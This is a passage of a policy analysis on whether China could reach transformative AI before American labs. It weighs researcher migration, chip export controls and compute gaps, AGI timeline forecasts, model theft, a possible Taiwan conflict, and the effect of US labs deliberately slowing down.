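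On the other hand, by recruiting almost only Chinese researchers, China passes up nearly half of the world's best, including most of the non-Chinese staff at American labs, who know things those labs don't publish. Foreigners might also help with the weakness that Yao Shunyu of Tencent described, a reluctance to work on problems that nobody has shown to be solvable. A few dozen people with experience of such work could contribute more than one would expect from so small a group. But American companies try hardest to keep these people, who also have the most to lose from travel limits.

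Hazell was therefore right that few foreign researchers would come, but this has held China back less than he expected. Chinese labs probably miss out on some original ideas, but they have still stayed within months of the frontier.

### Whether researchers follow the chips

After the November rule on rented compute, a Shanghai investor warned in Mint that talent might follow computing power out of China. This is plausible for people who train large models, since they can't do their jobs without chips. But China's share of NeurIPS authors rose by about half between 2022 and 2025, even though the export controls were in force and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

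That record is less reassuring for China than it looks, because many conference papers need few chips, and labs that needed many could rent them abroad until November. If the new rule against renting holds, 2027 will be a much better test.

Chinese researchers who want more chips may also find it easier to change companies than countries. The US has made its visas harder to get, and the most important people need Beijing's permission to travel. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai could lose researchers to them, but those researchers would still be in China. That might even help the strongest Chinese lab by bringing together some of the people and chips now spread among competitors. A foreign researcher with offers from London and Beijing, however, can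 choose London, and a shortage of chips in Beijing is one more reason to do so.

### When AI does the research

The number of researchers will matter less as AI does more of their work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and its AI systems do as much research as another 9,000 would. Hiring 100 more people increases the human staff by 10% but total research labor by only 1%. By the same rough formula, the lab speeds up by about 0.5%, compared with nearly 5% if it had no AI systems. The lab could add far more labor by getting more chips to run AI researchers, so a country short of chips would gain little from recruiting abroad.

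This calculation treats people and AI systems as interchangeable, which they aren't yet. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people still decide what to try, they direct far more work with each decision, and those who decide well become more valuable. Meta offered pay packages of $100 million in 2025, which suggests it expected good judgment to stay scarce. In that case, China would gain little from attracting thousands of ordinary foreign researchers but could gain a lot from a dozen exceptional ones, at least until AI systems can choose the experiments too.

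## How the answer changes with the date

A chip shortage can keep China from reaching transformative AI first only while the shortage lasts. China has almost no time to end the shortage if transformative AI arrives in the next two years, but plenty if it takes until the 2040s. Serious forecasts cover that whole range.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center". This describes a level of intelligence, so a lab could reach it with an expensive system that only its own staff could use.

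The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panelists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and when that would happen if it did.

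Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. About 1,900 people had answered by July 2026.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | By 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI on the strict definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
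| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI on the strict definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Without that assumption, the estimates imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The same experts expect large effects sooner. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did without beating professionals at every kind of desk work, so their median date for transformative AI would probably be well before 2050.

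The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date, though most revisions in 2025 had been to later dates. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Arrival around 2030 is a reasonable middle guess, but plans should also allow for earlier and later dates.

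### Arrival by 2028

Nearly all the limits on Chinese chips would still hold in 2028. SMIC would have no EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory would be scarce, and Huawei would make a few percent of the computing power that Nvidia makes. Most of the harm from the November rule on rented compute would also come in this period. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Mint. The startups are in more danger than Alibaba, because they make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money.

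The movement of researchers would matter much less. China already has enough good researchers to follow closely, and students who start doctorates now won't finish by 2028. But its researchers would be short of chips for experiments, and the shortage would be worse if AI did most of the research. In that case, by the rough formula used earlier, a lab with a fifth of its rival's compute would progress on its own at 20% of the rival's speed, instead of about 40%. If copying still closed a tenth of the gap each month, the steady lag would grow from six months to eight.

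Something unusual would have to happen for China to be strictly first. A Chinese lab might discover a method that needs very little compute and keep it secret, or American labs might slow down drastically while Chinese labs carried on.

China could come a close second much more easily. One commenter on *China-AI forecasts* predicted that China would have AGI within about a year of an American lab, even without stealing the model, or in two to four years if it somehow lacked the key ideas. The commenter reasoned that the leading American lab would use only a small part of America's chips, so China could match the run by pooling its own once it knew what to do. China could clearly do this for a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take about 3% of its computing power. If transformative AI arrives early, the chip argument is therefore very strong on the strict meaning of "first" but weak on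 the loosest one.

### Arrival in the early 2030s

The AI Futures Project expected AI research to accelerate decisively in 2027–28, but granted that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s instead. The group thought that if the US enforced its export controls poorly, China could make significant amounts of its own chips by the early 2030s, and the American lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It thought strict enforcement would preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later.

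Expecting the US to have almost no lead in 2030 now looks too pessimistic. Even in Epoch AI's projection favorable to Huawei, the company's 2030 output is only 12–18% of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. The training run in *AI 2027* would take almost two-thirds of the compute China can use today, but only 16–24% of what Huawei would make in a single year under the 2030 projection. One large Chinese company could then plausibly own enough chips for the run, though it would still have fewer chips than its American rivals for experiments and for serving users.

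Chinese labs would also have had several years of experience training on domestic chips, so they would depend much less on Nvidia's software. In the United States, any fall in the number of foreign students in 2026 would start to cause a shortage of new PhDs. Whether that mattered would depend on how much of the research AI was doing by then.

The US could lose its lead through ordinary bad luck. American companies now borrow heavily to build data centers, so a credit squeeze or a few years of disappointing revenue could force them to cut back while the Chinese government kept paying for chip factories. Electricity could also run short again. Either setback would probably have to coincide with good Chinese progress in memory chips and lithography to put a Chinese lab first, and that combination seems much more plausible in 2032 than in 2028.

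### Arrival after 2040

The AI Futures Project thought that even strict enforcement would delay China's independence in chips only until 2035–40. China's chips might still be a generation behind the best foreign ones after that, but China would have had at least a decade to build factories, and it could make up for worse chips by using more of them and powering them with cheap electricity. By then, the researchers now studying at Chinese universities would be running its labs.

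*China-AI forecasts* argues that slow growth and weak rule of law would hold China back even over this longer period. A poor country can reach middle income by using existing technology. To become rich, it needs new companies that compete at the frontier, and governments that protect well-connected businesses tend to hinder them. By the post's count, only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong have gone from low to high income without oil wealth in the past 70 years. It also finds that, leaving out oil states and microstates, Singapore and Hong Kong are the only two of 53 rich countries and territories that aren't democracies.

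Four successes are not much to generalize from, and according to the post, reforms are considerably more likely after Xi Jinping's death. Chinese AI companies have also come within months of the frontier while average income in China is still close to the world average. Weak institutions may slow these companies, but evidently haven't kept them from competing at the frontier.

After 2040, a Chinese chip shortage would do little to help American labs stay ahead. They would have to rely on better research, more money or better access to talent, and the US could lose its lead even if nothing in particular went wrong.

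### Stolen models and methods

Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file, as Lennart Heim explained on ChinaTalk. Anyone who steals the file gets the model without training it.

If a Chinese lab stole the best American model, its lag would fall to zero that day. The lag would then grow, because the American lab would still have more chips for improving the model. If the steady gap were six months, the formula for the lag gives almost three months half a year after the theft and just over four months after a year. The Chinese lab would also need chips to run the model, and could run fewer copies than the American lab. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both methods and finished models but never fully catches up.

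If a Chinese lab stole a transformative model, China would still be second by a few days or weeks, because the American lab would already have had it. To be first, the Chinese lab would have to steal the model just before the transformative one and take the final step before the American lab did. The most likely opportunity would be a period when the American lab was holding back for safety reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has called for stronger protection against model theft alongside slower development.

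The risk is hard to quantify, but the labs had a lot of security work to do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of the industry. Anthropic has also moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters.

Methods are easier to steal than models because they fit in a person's head. Heim said someone could leave the right party in San Francisco with ideas that greatly increase what a lab gets from its chips. Chris Miller wondered whether such ideas can be followed like recipes or depend on experience that is hard to pass on. Thieves have taken designs from ASML, for example, but nobody can build its machines from blueprints alone. Heim thought the need for experience was less of an obstacle in AI, a much younger field.

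ChinaTalk's December 2026 article on an American slowdown gives the best estimate of how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones. It cites IFP's calculation that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is a bit larger, because Chinese labs also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, hear about new techniques and sometimes steal secrets. On these figures, stolen methods have so far helped China much less than distillation, although one very important secret could change that.

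### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade could stop TSMC from making the chips that American labs depend on. Those labs would still have their existing chips, while SMIC could keep making chips in mainland China. Of the foreign policy experts surveyed in CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53% thought a US–China conflict would affect how widely the most advanced AI capabilities are spread in 2035.

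Estimates of how a war would affect the contest between labs are hard to find, and one reader pointed out that the AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't include a war. If the US has 72% of the world's roughly 50 million H100e, it has 36 million, while China can use 4.5 million. If TSMC stopped production now and Chinese companies made 3.3–6.6 million H100e a year, the range implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2028, China would need five to ten years to catch up, by a rough calculation.

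China could take longer to match the American stock of chips, because a war over Taiwan would probably also cut Chinese factories off from foreign tools and parts. But the American stock would shrink as old chips failed and became harder to replace, which would shorten the wait. The calculation also leaves out factories outside Taiwan. Even so, a war in 2027 would be unlikely to let China reach transformative AI first by 2028. A war in 2029 would threaten an American lead in the mid-2030s far more, because American labs could go years without their main source of new chips while China's own production grew.

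### Looser or tighter controls

Controls work by changing how much compute China has. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, produces a 13-month lead, as IFP's figures suggest, then each doubling adds a little over three months.

Hürriyet Daily News cites an October estimate by IFP that rented chips could have supplied about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Losing that third would add about two months to China's lag. Losing both the smuggled and the rented chips it uses today, about 45% of its compute, would add almost three months. Nvidia may help curb smuggling, since it announced on November 30 that it could now track where its chips are.

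These are averages, and labs that rent most of their chips would suffer much more. On average, though, distillation seems to matter more than smuggling and renting chips. IFP estimates that the lag would rise to about 13 months if American labs stopped distillation completely, and to about 16 if China also lost its smuggled and rented chips. A 16-month lag falls within the 12–24 months in Anthropic's favorable scenario, but it would require every measure to succeed completely, which is unlikely.

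Loosening the controls would have modest effects at first. Delivering all 900,000 approved chips as H200s would raise China's compute by a fifth and cut its lag by less than a month. People at Chinese technology companies told Mint in January that the H200 was no longer good enough for training the best models. Many H200s are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, so Beijing could ease the shortage a little by letting them in.

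A lasting reversal of export controls would matter far more. If Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's newest chips for several years, Chinese companies could buy as many as they could afford, and the chip argument would depend on how much they could spend. Selling advanced chipmaking machines would help China less by 2028 but more in the 2030s. Washington has already reversed itself on the H20 and the H200, so neither change is far-fetched.

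### Deliberate delay by American labs

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that competitors gain much less than six weeks from Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model from November to January. Lifland reports that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the training run can use whatever the staff learn.

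Restricting what a lab does with a finished model has a larger effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that if the leading lab did this throughout the acceleration of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60–90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5–5 months, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their pace.

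American labs probably wouldn't keep their entire lead over Chinese labs if they slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six more months to copy it. Limits on American compute would reduce the lead more, but by IFP's figures, giving up half of that compute would reduce it by only about three months.

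The formula for the lag gives a similar answer. Suppose American labs slowed to half their present speed, while Chinese labs could make progress at 40% of the present American speed on their own and still closed a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The lag would then settle at:

(0.5 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 1 month

American labs would stay barely ahead. China would eventually pass them if they slowed to less than 40% of their present speed, and would do so in about nine months if they stopped completely. The 40% figure assumes a fivefold gap in compute. With IFP's 16-fold gap, Chinese labs would progress more slowly on their own and would be about two months behind if American labs ran at half speed.

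In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risks, but he puts the American lead at six to 12 months. A delay that long would therefore preserve the lead only if Chinese labs slowed down too, and his plan includes coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

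In July the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By then the chip shortage would probably be over, so the US would give up its best protection against being overtaken. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far too short for such a delay and thinks the delay would require an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

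### Probabilities that China comes first

The best-known estimate comes from Lin Junyang of Alibaba. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, he guessed that the chance of any Chinese company leapfrogging companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in the next three to five years (by 2029–31) was 20% or less. The question he was asked didn't mention transformative AI, and he answered it on the spot, ten months before Washington restricted rented chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic at the same event but gave no number.

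Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) had a community forecast of 25% in October 2025, with a range of 15–50%, from only 17 participants. Ambiguous cases count as a yes, which should raise the forecast a little. The question is also about size, and the largest model in 2035 needn't be the best one, let alone the first transformative one.

Expert panels have mostly considered other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive, not where. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, Brandt and Segal report that almost all members of a panel agreed that how frontier AI would be distributed in 2035 was highly uncertain.

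Lin's guess is the most useful of these if transformative AI arrives by about 2030, because he had inside knowledge of what a large Chinese lab could do with its chips. It is probably too high as an estimate of China being strictly first by 2028, because it covered a period of up to five years and he gave it as an upper limit. The Metaculus forecast is the only one for the mid-2030s, and it is too small and too indirect to rely on heavily.
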